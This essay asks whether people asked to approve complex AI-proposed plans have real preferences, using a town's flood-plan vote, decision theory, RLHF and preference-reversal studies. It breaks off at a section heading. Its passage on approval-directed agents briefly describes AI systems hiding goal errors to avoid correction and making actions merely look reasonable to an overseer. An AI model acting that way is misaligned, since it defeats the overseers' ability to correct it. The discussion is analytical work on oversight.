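# Asking people to approve plans whose consequences they cannot understand

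## What a person is asked to do when approving a plan

Many AI systems that act on someone's behalf ask for approval first. The system proposes a plan, meaning any course of action it could carry out, from a single command to thousands of steps. A person, the approver, then accepts the plan, rejects it, scores it or picks it over another. Because approval comes before the consequences, it can only rest on what the approver expects. This causes considerable trouble when the plan is too long, too technical or too far-reaching for the approver to work out what it would do. Researchers in AI safety, decision theory and economics have all written about how much approval is worth in such cases.

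Suppose a town council on a river that floods asks an AI system for a plan to cut flood losses over the next thirty years and receives 600 linked steps. In some, the town buys 200 houses on the low bank, knocks them down and lets the land flood in wet winters. Others set when each pumping station starts and stops, or rewrite the terms on which the town insures its buildings. The pump rules only make sense if the low bank is empty, and the insurance price only holds if the pumps follow the rules, so the council can't strike out the steps it dislikes and keep the rest. As an alternative to this buyout plan, the system offers a wall plan, which leaves the houses alone and relies on higher walls and bigger pumps. The councillors, who include a retired teacher, a builder and two shopkeepers, vote in a fortnight.

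### What "I prefer this plan" means in the textbook

To prefer one option to another, in the usual philosophical sense, is to judge it more desirable or more worth choosing. The standard account of how to form such judgements under uncertainty is expected utility theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* presents it, a person choosing between acts needs a list of the possible outcomes, a probability for each outcome given each act, and a number for each outcome, its utility, that measures how much the person wants it. The expected utility of an act A is the sum, over all outcomes o, of probability times utility:

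EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

The theory recommends the act with the highest total. Here is the flood choice, cut down to three outcomes, with one councillor's numbers:

| Outcome over thirty years | Utility | Probability, buyout plan | Probability, wall plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town centre stays dry, houses remain | 100 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Town centre stays dry, 200 households have moved | 60 | 0.9 | 0 |
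| Town centre floods badly | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The buyout plan comes to 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 0 = 54. The wall plan comes to 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60, so this councillor should prefer the wall plan. But if the walls leave a 50% chance of a bad flood rather than 40%, the wall plan drops to 50 and the councillor should prefer the buyout.

The utilities matter just as much. A colleague who ranks the three outcomes in the same order, but puts the middle one at 70, gets 63 for the buyout plan and should vote the other way. So the councillor has to know how far apart the outcomes are, as well as their order. The usual way to find out is to offer gambles, a method that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) traces to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Giving the dry town with the households gone a utility of 60 means that the councillor would be equally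 happy with that outcome for certain or a gamble with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst.

Nobody fills in such a table for 600 steps. If twenty of them could each go well or badly, there would be more than a million combinations to evaluate. The theory is meant to describe how people should choose, and many philosophers doubt that it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a companion article on rival theories, lists problems with infinite values, goods that are hard to compare, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Even a councillor who rejects the formula needs some idea of what might happen, how likely it is and how much it matters, so the formula is useful here mainly for showing which of these can be missing.

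### Three ways to fall short

The councillors may be unable to predict what the plan will do. Suppose step 212 lowers the water level at which the eastern pumps start. The retired teacher understands every word of the step but can't work out that, once the town has emptied the low bank, the new rule will push water across the road to the next village whenever it rains for a week. The teacher lacks the probabilities of the plan's outcomes. If somebody has the missing information, sharing it solves the problem, and here one sentence about the road would be enough. This isn't possible when the system has no forecast either, or when the danger is an unforeseen contingency, a possibility that nobody has thought of.

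Reading a plan more carefully may not reveal its problems, because they often depend on information outside the plan. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners who review plans from coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software. One described a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction recorded deep in another team's wiki.

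Suppose the system gives the councillors a complete and correct forecast that they can't understand. The new insurance pays out according to the river gauge, regardless of the actual damage, and the forecast gives the spread of uninsured losses under each pattern of pump failure. The builder reads it twice and still can't tell on which streets residents would have to pay for their own repairs. More information of the same kind makes the forecast harder to understand. Teaching, an adviser or a plain summary might help, though with a summary the council has to trust whoever decided what to leave out.

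Five of the ten people whom Felder and colleagues interviewed had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could reverse the work later or meant to inspect the result. This is sensible with software, but a council cannot reverse the demolition of 200 houses.

The hardest case to fix is the councillor who fully understands the buyout plan but has no settled view. The plan would cut the risk of a bad flood in the centre from 40% to 10% and eliminate a neighbourhood where some families have lived for four generations. Neither consequence is technical, and a councillor can understand both without knowing whether the trade is worth it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, in which it is doubtful that a person should be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Decision theorists call such a person's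 preferences incomplete, which is different from caring equally about both options.

More facts won't solve this problem, because no fact is missing. The person might form a view by walking the low bank, arguing with neighbours or sleeping on it, but that process would have helped to create the preference, and a different process might have created a different one. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that this is normal, and that people generally construct their preferences from reasons and values.

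Each councillor votes yes or no, and the minutes record a yes the same way whether the councillor was confident or baffled. Some economists define preference as whatever a person chooses. By that definition, everyone who votes has a preference, because the vote forces a choice. Most philosophers and decision theorists treat preference as a judgement that explains the choice, so on their view a person can vote without having a preference.

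### How AI systems use these judgements

Developers use human judgements to train AI systems and, later, to control what the trained systems may do.

The best-known training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the basic steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They show people several of its answers to the same request, ask which they prefer, and use those choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score new answers. Then they have the language model produce many answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

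People can give their verdicts as ratings (this plan gets four out of five) or as comparisons (this plan is better than that one). Developers mostly train on comparisons. Some ask people to mark on an eight-point scale how much better one answer is, but keep only which answer won. An answer wins by being better than the alternative, so a bad flood plan can win if the other plan is worse. Developers now also mix in verdicts from AI models, in proportions that the leading companies do not disclose.

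Turning verdicts into scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The most common one in this field, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, has the forbidding name of Boltzmann rationality. It says that the probability of choosing an option c is proportional to

exp(β × EU(c))

where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With β at zero the choice is a coin toss. For the councillor above, whose expected utilities are 60 and 54, a β of 0.1 gives about a 65% chance of choosing the wall plan, and a β of 1 gives more than 99%.

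In this model, mistakes are random noise, like those of a tired approver who sometimes clicks the wrong button, so with enough votes they average out and leave the real preference. This fits the flood council badly. Councillors who can't see what step 212 does to the next village will all err in the same direction, and polling a hundred of them would only make the error look more certain. If they have no settled view and split evenly, anyone applying the model will conclude that the two plans are equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the model for these reasons, arguing that human errors are systematic and that utility functions assume complete preferences. Lambert acknowledges that RLHF assumes human preferences exist in some form. Errors at this stage also spread, because the reward model will go on to score plans that no person has looked at.

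Once a system is in use, the person's judgement determines whether it may proceed, as is familiar from coding agents. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a Manual mode in which Claude Code stops and asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* sets out a similar policy for Codex, which also runs inside a sandbox that limits what it can access. Several coding agents also have a plan mode, in which the agent reads the existing code, drafts a list of the changes it intends to make, and waits while the developer questions or revises the draft.

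Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the prompts about single actions but reject 39% of plans. The company has since handed most decisions about single actions to a second model, which blocks those it classes as risky. OpenAI has done much the same with Auto-review, under which Codex stops for a human about 200 times less often than in manual mode. If this continues, the decisions left for people will increasingly be large ones, such as whether to go ahead with a plan at all.

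### Why people want approval anyway

People are usually asked to approve plans for the sake of safety. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this is the purpose of the approval prompts, but acknowledges that people stop paying close attention after enough of them. Arbital's *Safe plan identification and verification*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a more ambitious version. The user conveys the task and which side effects are acceptable, the system finds a plan, and the user can then ask further questions to verify that the plan is all right. Approval works as a safety check only if the approver is more likely to refuse a bad plan than a good one. Approving everything adds no safety, and refusing at random is as likely to block a good plan as a bad one.

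Consent, by contrast, requires that people know roughly what they are agreeing to and are free to refuse. Patients consent to operations whose course they cannot predict. The buyout plan takes people's homes, so they are entitled to a say in it, directly or at least through a council. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that users cared whether an agent's action matched what they had wanted, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. An approver can have all of this without being able to predict everything the plan will do.

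A person who approves a plan also takes responsibility for it. After the next flood, residents will ask who decided, and they can find the councillors' names in the recorded vote, whether or not those councillors understood what they were voting on. Councillors have good reason to be nervous about this, because an approval step can shift blame onto people who never had much control over the result.

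Of these reasons, safety depends most on the approver's judgement being right, and there is some direct evidence on how often it is. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, gave 126 people a pool of 300 multi-step maths and trivia questions, each with two step-by-step plans written by language models. People said which plan they thought would help them more, then followed one assigned at random. The researchers scored the plans by how accurately and quickly people solved the questions with them, correcting for skill. The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one 52% of the time in maths and 56% in trivia, compared with 50% expected by chance. People also did about as well with the plan they had passed over as with the one they had picked, so their choices did not reliably identify what worked better for them personally.

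Participants worked on three-minute problems and could use a calculator or a search engine, so the council's position is plainly worse. But the researchers had checked the plans beforehand, and most of them worked. The result shows how well people can tell a good plan from a slightly better one, but not whether they can spot a disastrous one, which matters most when they are asked to approve a plan. Only seven participants failed the study's attention checks, some of which included a clearly wrong plan.

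If the council refused every plan it couldn't follow, it would lose good plans along with bad ones. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, which proposes systems that take whichever action their overseer would rate highest, Paul Christiano points out that the best decision may have consequences the overseer would welcome but could not have anticipated. When people can't foresee, follow or weigh a plan's consequences, does their stated preference about it carry any information about whether the plan is good for them? If it carries little, can a design built on human approval do without that preference?

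## Checking whether the person has a preference to state

A councillor who says "I prefer the buyout plan" may be reporting an existing view or forming one because somebody asked, and may not know which. Philosophers, psychologists and economists have identified several things that a person can lack and still answer confidently. A follow-up question suited to the case will often show what is missing.

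### Undecided or indifferent?

Expected utility theory includes the completeness axiom, which states that for any two options A and B, a person ranks A at least as high as B, B at least as high as A, or both. If both hold, the person is indifferent. The axiom rules out the case where neither holds. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to building this axiom into AI training and list alternatives that don't require it, such as giving each option several scores or a range.

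A councillor who is indifferent between two plans won't state a preference, and neither will one who can't rank them. Philosophers distinguish the two cases with the small-improvement test, which Joseph Raz made well known in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). The test is to improve one option slightly and ask again. Someone who is indifferent between A and B, and who prefers the improved version, A+, to A, must also prefer A+ to B. If they still can't choose between A+ and B, they weren't indifferent between A and B.

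In the flood example, the wall plan scored 60. The buyout plan scored 54 when the outcome "centre dry, 200 households gone" had a utility of 60, and 63 when it had a utility of 70. A councillor who gives that outcome a utility of 66⅔ has an exact tie between the plans, since 0.9 × 66⅔ = 60. Suppose the system then adds a playground on the cleared land, worth one point whatever happens. The buyout plan rises to 61 and the tie breaks, as it would with any improvement, however small.

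Another councillor can't decide between valuations of 60 and 70. With the playground, the buyout plan scores 55 on one valuation and 64 on the other, against 60 for the wall plan, so the councillor still can't rank them. The buyout plan would need a bonus of more than six points to come out ahead on both valuations, and the wall plan would need a bonus of more than three. Within that nine-point band the councillor has no ranking, so a vote for one of the two options on the ballot doesn't show a preference.

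The test works only if the person notices the bonus and wants it, so it is worth asking whether they prefer the buyout plan with the playground to the plan without it. Even then, the result has more than one explanation. The councillor may have a ranking they haven't worked out yet, in which case there is usually some fact they would like to look up first. The philosopher John Broome has argued that many such cases are vague, so that it is neither clearly true nor clearly false that one option is better. That distinction is of little use on an approval form, but the form can offer "I can't rank these" as a separate answer from "they're equally good".

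Leaving that answer out can do damage when a system asks repeatedly. Suppose the council accepts the buyout plan with the playground. The system then proposes switching to the wall plan, and the councillor who can't rank the two agrees. Later the system proposes the buyout plan without the playground. The councillor can't rank that against the wall plan either, and agrees again. The council has ended up with a strictly worse version of the plan it started with, although no single approval went against anybody's preferences. Somebody could catch this by checking each new proposal against a record of what the council has already given up.

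### Answers that depend on the question

A person may firmly rank two options, then reverse the ranking an hour later because the question has changed. In the classic demonstration, *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) paired bets with nearly equal average payoffs. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, worth $3.95 on average. The riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, worth $3.94.

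In the first experiment, 173 students chose one bet from each pair and marked how strongly they preferred it. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each one, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Somebody with a settled preference should put the higher price on the bet they chose. But when these students had chosen the safer bet, they put a higher price on the riskier one 83% of the time, and 127 of them did so every time they had chosen the safer bet. When they had chosen the riskier bet, they put a higher price on the safer one only about 6% of the time.

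The students were not indifferent either. On a four-point scale, they rated the strength of their preference for the safer bet at 3.10 on average when they later contradicted it and 3.06 when they later stuck to it. Asking approvers how sure they are would not have identified the unreliable answers.

Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute the reversals to people using different methods to price bets and to choose between them. To set a price, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so people compare them feature by feature. A second experiment with 49 pairs of bets supports this explanation. The size of the possible losses predicted people's choices but not their prices, and the size of the possible winnings predicted their prices but not their choices.

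Random mistakes can't produce this pattern. If each person had one true ranking and sometimes misreported it, the best fit to the data would have equal numbers of reversals in both directions. In the first experiment, 42.5% of all answers were reversals away from the safer bet and 3.1% were reversals away from the riskier one. The Boltzmann model can't represent this imbalance because it allows only for noise.

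In a third experiment, most students were still inconsistent even with money at stake and time to reflect. The 14 students played the bets for real on a roulette wheel and answered every question three times. Before the final answer, the experimenter reminded them of their first two and urged them to reconsider. Six students still reversed at every opportunity, and five more did so sometimes. The experimenter then interviewed these eleven and tried to talk them out of the reversals. Six changed at least one answer with little persuasion, three changed only after hearing how a trader could use their answers to take points off them indefinitely, and two refused to change anything. Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same effect among gamblers in Las Vegas.

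Economists had good reason to hope this was a mistake, since most of their theory assumes that people have stable preferences. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) openly set out to discredit the result. They listed 13 possible explanations, including weak incentives, confusion, and the fact that the original experimenters were psychologists. They let participants say they didn't care which bet they got, asked for some choices before the prices and some after, and compared a group paid a flat fee with a group playing for real money.

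| Group | Chose the safer bet, then priced the riskier one higher | Chose the riskier bet, then priced the safer one higher |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee, 44 people | 71 of 127 choices (56%) | 14 of 137 choices (10%) |
| Real stakes, 46 people | 69 of 99 choices (70%) | 22 of 174 choices (13%) |

The reversals persisted despite everything on the list that Grether and Plott could test. The jump from 56% to 70% is doubtful evidence that money made things worse, though people often cite it as proof. Predicted reversals made up about a quarter of all pairs in both groups. The percentages count only the pairs where someone chose the safer bet, and the people playing for money chose it less often. The experiment does show that paying people to take care did not eliminate the reversals. Collins and James (2015) describe the phenomenon as robust to these variations, although they say a later experiment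 by James Cox and David Grether made it less common by using repeated market trading.

The experimenters deliberately made the bets in each pair nearly equal in value. In the first experiment, choosing the "wrong" one cost at most 28 cents on average, and in most pairs a cent or nothing. Someone asked to approve a plan may therefore still reliably prefer a dry town to a flooded one, even if their answers flip between nearly equal options. But the same students made much larger errors when pricing the bets, asking on average $3.56 more for the riskier ones than they were worth.

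The flood plans are structured like these bets. The buyout plan offers a high chance of a decent outcome, and the wall plan offers a lower chance of a better one. If councillors behave like the students, some will vote for the buyout plan but name a higher figure for the wall plan when the treasurer asks what each would be worth to the town in money. The test is therefore to compare their votes with their valuations. Comparing votes with ratings would be a weaker test, because earlier work by Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that ratings and choices both depend mostly on the probabilities, so they can agree for that reason alone.

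### Possibilities nobody has thought of

French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, but the bowls bred the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever. The doctors had a clear preference for the bowls, which was sensible given the possibilities they had thought of. Karni and Vierø (2013) use the case in *Reverse Bayesianism* to illustrate a gap in ordinary probability theory. Bayesian updating, the standard rule for learning from evidence, removes possibilities or shifts weight among them, but it has no procedure for adding new ones.

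Karni and Vierø build the list of states from the available acts and their possible consequences. A state specifies which consequence each act would have. With two plans and three possible consequences there are 3² = 9 states, and discovering a fourth consequence raises this to 16. Discovering a third plan would instead split each of the nine states into three, one for each consequence the new plan could have. They assume that the person always has complete preferences over the options known at the time, and that a discovery does not change how the person ranks gambles over the old consequences or acts that differ only in the old states.

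From these assumptions they derive a rule for revising probabilities. When new possibilities appear, the old ones all give up probability in the same proportion, so that the ratios between them stay the same:

π(s) / π(s′) = π*(s) / π*(s′)

Here π is the person's probability before the discovery, π* is the probability after it, and s and s′ are any two old states that the person thought possible. (If the discovery is a new act, the states on the right become the groups of finer states into which the old ones have split.)

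The councillor who gives the middle outcome a utility of 70 prefers the buyout plan by 63 to 60. Then somebody points out that step 212 could flood the next village. If the councillor gives this new outcome a probability of 20%, the remaining 80% divides between a dry centre and a bad flood in the old ratio of nine to one, giving 72% and 8%. The buyout plan now comes to 0.72 × 70 = 50.4, plus 0.2 times the utility the councillor attaches to flooding the neighbours. It stays ahead of the wall plan's 60 only if that utility is above 48, nearly halfway from the worst outcome on the old list to the best.

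The rule supplied the 72% and the 8%, but the vote depends on two numbers it did not supply. One is the 20%, which Karni and Vierø acknowledge the rule cannot provide. The other is the value to place on a flooded village, which the councillor had no reason to consider until a moment ago. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesianism doesn't supply the starting probabilities either. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't help a council that has to vote before the discovery.

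Even the part about ratios is open to dispute. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson describe someone whose partner claims to be working late. The person sees the partner enter their best friend's house and concludes that the two are having an affair. A third friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise birthday party. This adds a possibility and also makes an affair less likely compared with the two being warm friends, so it is reasonable for the old ratio to change. The councillor's ratio could change too, because a system that overlooked the next village may also have been careless about the pumps. In that case, nine to one was too generous.

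The councillor might be able to put a value on the unknown in advance. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) extends the theory to people who suspect that their list of consequences is incomplete. It adds one more consequence, "none of the above", and gives it a utility. One of its examples is the choice between an established medicine and a new one that works better in tests, where either might have long-term side effects that nobody can yet describe. A person who fears the unknown gives "none of the above" a low utility, and one who finds it exciting gives it a high one. An approver could state this utility, and it can reasonably affect a choice. But it measures an attitude to surprises in general, so it would be the same whether the surprise turned out to be a rash or a stroke.

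To test whether the approver has a preference, an approval step can ask them to list the ways the plan could turn out and then give an answer. Another person or AI system adds an outcome that isn't on the list, and the approver answers again. If the answer changes with each addition, it depended on what the approver happened to think of first. If it stays the same through five additions, that is good evidence about those five outcomes and perhaps some evidence about similar ones.

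### Side effects that cancel out and side effects that don't

Nobody can trace all the consequences of a large plan, but people can still sometimes prefer one plan to another. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves works out when untraceable consequences matter to a decision and when they can be left out.

Helping an old lady across the road delays her and everyone behind her by a few seconds. This changes who meets whom, which children people conceive, and eventually which dictators come to power. These effects don't fade with time, and they are unlikely to actually cancel out, because if each one is as likely to be good as bad, their combined size tends to grow with the square root of their number. So nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping will turn out to be the better act over all of time.

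The untraceable effects of helping someone or walking past cancel out in expectation. For every story in which helping leads to a dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past does. If each story has probability q and the dictator would do harm h, the first makes helping worse by qh and the second makes it better by qh, so the net difference is zero. Greater knowledge would change the verdict, but without it the untraceable effects give no reason to prefer either act, and the person can decide based on the effects they can foresee. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and considers it harmless.

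Complex cluelessness is the harmful kind. It arises when there are real reasons to think that one act's unforeseen effects will tend to be better than another's, real reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves gives the example of a charity that hands out bednets against malaria. Charity evaluators count the deaths the nets prevent among small children. Saving those children also affects the size of the population for decades, which could matter more than everything the evaluators counted. There are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume that they balance.

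The argument about the old lady relies on a principle of indifference, under which people give equal probability to possibilities when they have no more reason to believe one than another. Applied without restriction, the principle contradicts itself. If all I know is that you're about to take a book from a shelf, the probability that the book is red is one half if the possibilities are red and not red, but much smaller if they are red, blue, green and so on. Greaves answers that some restricted version must be right, since everybody uses one for coin tosses and medical trials depend on one. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes this answer, arguing that the line between simple and complex cases does not hold. If that is correct, more plans are troublesome in the way complex cases are.

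The buyout and wall plans are a complex case. Higher walls may encourage people to build behind them, which would make a rare flood wall failure far worse. Emptying the low bank may take customers away from the shops, or it may give the town a riverside park that attracts visitors. Each of these is a reason with its own mechanism, so the councillor can't dismiss the fear about new building by saying that *not* raising the walls might encourage just as much of it.

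Greaves explores the idea that in such cases, if the evidence doesn't single out one probability, a person should have a set of them. In the councillor's case, the wall plan came to 60 if the walls left a 40% chance of a bad flood and 50 if they left a 50% chance, while the buyout plan came to 54 either way. If both estimates are reasonable, a liberal rule, which permits any plan that no rival beats on every estimate, permits both plans. A restrictive rule permits neither, because it rules out any plan that a rival beats on even one estimate. Greaves also takes seriously the sceptical reply that a rational person simply settles on one probability and acts on it. That would produce a vote, but the vote would depend on which probability in the range the councillor happened to settle on.

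This suggests a two-part test. When someone raises a distant side effect of one plan, the approver looks for an equally plausible way the other plan could cause it. If they find one, they can drop the side effect. For each side effect that remains, the approver gives the lowest and highest probabilities they consider reasonable, and someone recalculates which plan is preferred at each. If the answer differs, the approver should say so, because a simple yes would not show that their preference depends on the probability used.

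### Outcomes that change the person judging them

Suppose a vampire offers to make you one too, and you have to decide whether to believe your friends who accepted. They all say that it's marvellous, and that you can't understand why until you have done it. The philosopher L. A. Paul (2019) uses this case in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* to introduce a problem about choices such as having a child, emigrating or joining the army.

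Some experiences teach people something they could not have imagined beforehand. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of tasting durian for the first time. Some experiences also change what a person cares about most. Paul reserves the word "transformative" for experiences that do both. She argues, roughly, that people often make large personal choices by imagining what life would be like on each path and comparing them, but nobody can know what a transformative experience will be like until they have had it. A person choosing in this way therefore can't assign a value to that path. The experience will also change the preferences they would use to judge it, so it is unclear whether their present self or their future self should set the standard.

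Testimony from people who have had an experience is of limited help to someone deciding whether to have it. Parents can describe what having a child was like for them, but on Paul's view they can't tell a childless person what it will be like for that person. Testimony from the vampires in Paul's example is also suspect because the bite may have caused their enthusiasm.

Richard Pettigrew's *Transformative Experience and Decision Theory* (2015) offers one of the main replies. People who don't know how much they will value an outcome can treat that value as one more uncertain fact and average over the possibilities. Suppose that among families who have moved out of flood zones elsewhere, 70% rate their new life at 80 and 30% rate it at 20. A family that resembles them, and knows nothing else relevant, can put the value of moving at 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62 without having to imagine the new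 house.

Paul answers that such figures leave out what the person wanted to know: what that particular life would be like. On this view, someone who has a child because survey averages favour it is no longer deciding from their own perspective. I find this persuasive for a couple deciding whether to have a baby but much less so for a council. Councillors aren't voting on what their own lives will feel like, and residents would be alarmed if the council ignored evidence from other towns.

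Averaging the survey answers does less to settle whose standards to use. Families who have moved answer with the preferences they have now. If moving weakened their attachment to the old neighbourhood, a score of 80 may accurately measure their present contentment with a change they would once have regarded as a loss. Similarly, thirty years after the demolition, most of the town's residents will never have known the low bank, and they may well approve of the park.

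The change can also happen through many small steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* points out that smiling at a new acquaintance, or having coffee or dinner with them, isn't transformative, yet decades later the relationship may have changed everything a person cares about. Someone who approves a long plan one step at a time may therefore never reach a step that looks decisive.

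The person seeking approval can test for this by asking the approver to judge the outcome twice, once by what they care about now and once by what they expect to care about after living with it. The approver should see reports both from people who went through a similar change and from people who refused it, since each group has a reason to think it chose well. If the two judgements agree, the problem doesn't matter in practice. If they differ, there are two preferences, and the approver needs to state which one the approval expresses.

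### When people can't explain the plan they prefer

Most adults would say they know how a zip works but would struggle to explain it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, called this the illusion of explanatory depth. They showed people what a shallow and a deep understanding would look like, then asked them to rate their own understanding of various devices on a seven-point scale. The participants wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked and rated themselves again. They gave further ratings as they answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings fell once they had tried to explain the devices.

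General overconfidence doesn't fully explain the drop, which was much smaller, or absent, when Rozenblit and Keil asked about facts such as capital cities, procedures such as baking biscuits, or the plots of films. People know whether they can name a capital because they either produce the name or don't. With a mechanism, they recognise the parts and know what it is for, and they mistake this for knowing how it works. Devices with a high proportion of visible parts produced the most overconfidence. Councillors who walk past the pumping station every day may overestimate their grasp of the pump rules more than their grasp of the insurance terms, which have no visible parts.

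Philip Fernbach and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, tested the idea on public policy, which is closer to what the council faces. They asked Americans how strongly they supported or opposed policies such as a flat tax, a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions, and sanctions on Iran, and how well they understood each one. After trying to explain, step by step, how a policy would produce its effects, participants rated their understanding lower and took more moderate positions. Listing reasons for their position did not have the same moderating effect. In another experiment, people with strong views who had tried to explain the policy were less willing to give a small bonus payment to a group that campaigned for their side.

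If asking approvers to explain a plan both exposed their ignorance and made them more cautious, it would be very useful to anyone designing an approval step. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated earlier work on this idea in three preregistered studies, with 306, 405 and 343 participants. People again reported understanding a policy less after trying to explain it, but their positions did not become significantly more moderate, and they did not favour their own side any less.

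I would rely on the part that replicated. Asking someone to explain a plan is a decent way to find out whether they understand it, but a poor way to change their opinion of it. Keeping that opinion isn't necessarily unreasonable. A councillor may oppose the buyout plan because it forces people out of their homes, and that objection doesn't depend on how the pumps work. But an approver can also discover that they have no idea how the plan would keep the town dry and still support it as strongly as before, so the approval procedure has to specify what happens after a failed explanation.

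### Checks to run before recording a yes

The easiest check is to repeat the question. The council could vote informally, wait a week and vote again without seeing the first result. If a councillor switches without having learned anything new, the first vote was poor evidence of a preference. Matching answers are weaker evidence than they look, because someone who tosses a coin each time will give the same answer twice half the time, and three times a quarter of the time. People also remember what they said and like to be consistent. The students at the roulette wheel answered each question three times, with reminders, and most of them still contradicted themselves when the format changed.

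Asking the question in different ways can reveal some problems that repeating it misses. The council can choose between the plans and, on another day, put a price on each. It can read the forecast once as floods prevented and once as floods that will still happen. It can also check whether adding a small bonus to either plan changes its choice. A councillor who favours the buyout plan throughout probably has a preference in the ordinary sense. That preference could still rest on a false forecast, since every version of the question would contain the same mistake about step 212.

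Asking the person to explain the plan in their own words is the only one of these checks that tests whether they understand the forecast. The explanation should describe how the plan leads to its results, because people can give reasons for liking a plan without understanding it. They can also seem to understand it, even unintentionally, by repeating the summary that came with it. Bluffing is harder when the question changes the case, such as asking what would happen to the insurance payout if the eastern pumps failed but the river gauge stayed low. Nobody can do this for all 600 steps, so the council would have to pick the few that determine most of the outcome, and it may need help identifying them.

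A councillor who fails a check may still have something useful to contribute. Someone who can't rank the two plans may be certain that both are better than doing nothing, and someone who can't explain the pumps may know better than anyone what the low bank means to the people who live there. The record should state what the person prefers and on which questions they have no preference. The lack of a preference may be a reason to choose a plan that keeps more options open.

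Passing the check doesn't guarantee that a person understands a plan's consequences, either. The doctors in Panama would presumably have recommended the bowls of water each week they were asked, however the question was phrased, and they could have explained exactly how the water stopped the ants.

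## Asking about single actions instead of whole plans

If people can't judge a whole plan, it may be better to ask them about single actions instead. The council could set aside the thirty-year question and decide only what the town should do next, such as whether to make an offer on one house on the low bank. That takes less foresight, and a mistake may show up in time to affect the next decision. In 2014 Paul Christiano proposed an AI system that would rely entirely on judgements of this kind. Researchers have argued about the idea ever since, and in 2025 a team at Google DeepMind trained systems using a version of it.

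### Hugh and Arthur

Christiano's essay, which Arbital reprints, describes a person called Hugh and an AI system called Arthur. Whenever Arthur has to act, it estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action after thinking it over, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. Christiano calls a system that follows this rule an approval-directed agent.

Hugh rarely has to rate anything, because Arthur acts on a prediction of his ratings. In the version easiest to describe, Arthur can put a probability on any English sentence. For every available action, it predicts the score from 0 to 1 that Hugh would give if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. In a version closer to present-day machine learning, Hugh rates some of Arthur's actions, perhaps long afterwards, and Arthur learns from those ratings to predict the others. Christiano considered the second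 version promising but would not have used it where the stakes were high.

Hugh is given only a few hours to think so that he remains recognisably himself. If he thought for a thousand years, he might stop caring about the real world or convince himself that he was living in a simulation.

Many researchers expected advanced AI systems to be goal-directed instead, taking whichever action best achieved a goal someone had given them. A goal-directed system told to keep the town centre dry would lower the starting level of the eastern pumps if that worked, whether or not the councillors would like the other results. An approval-directed system would lower it only if it expected the councillors to rate that action highly. But if the councillors have never thought about the next village, the system will expect a high rating, so it will also lower the level and flood the village.

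Christiano accepts this limitation. On his account, the lower of Arthur's and Hugh's abilities limits the quality of the decisions. If Arthur plays chess far better than Hugh and can predict exactly what Hugh would say, it will make the moves Hugh would make and lose whenever he would.

In return, mistakes should do less damage. A system with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error, since a correction would interfere with that goal. If Hugh is apathetic one week and rates actions carelessly, Arthur will just do careless work, and Hugh will probably notice. Christiano expects simple misunderstandings to leave Arthur "inert rather than actively malicious", and Hugh can guard against deeper ones by rating Arthur highly for asking him.

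There are exceptions, some of which Christiano lists. If the programmers accidentally describe somebody other than Hugh, that other person will want Arthur's actions to *look* reasonable to Hugh, so that Hugh doesn't fix the bug. An outsider who can enter false ratings can steer Arthur. Inaction can also be dangerous. A system that stops when confused is fine for drafting reports, but not for running the town's pumps during a flood.

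### Rating a drive across a bridge

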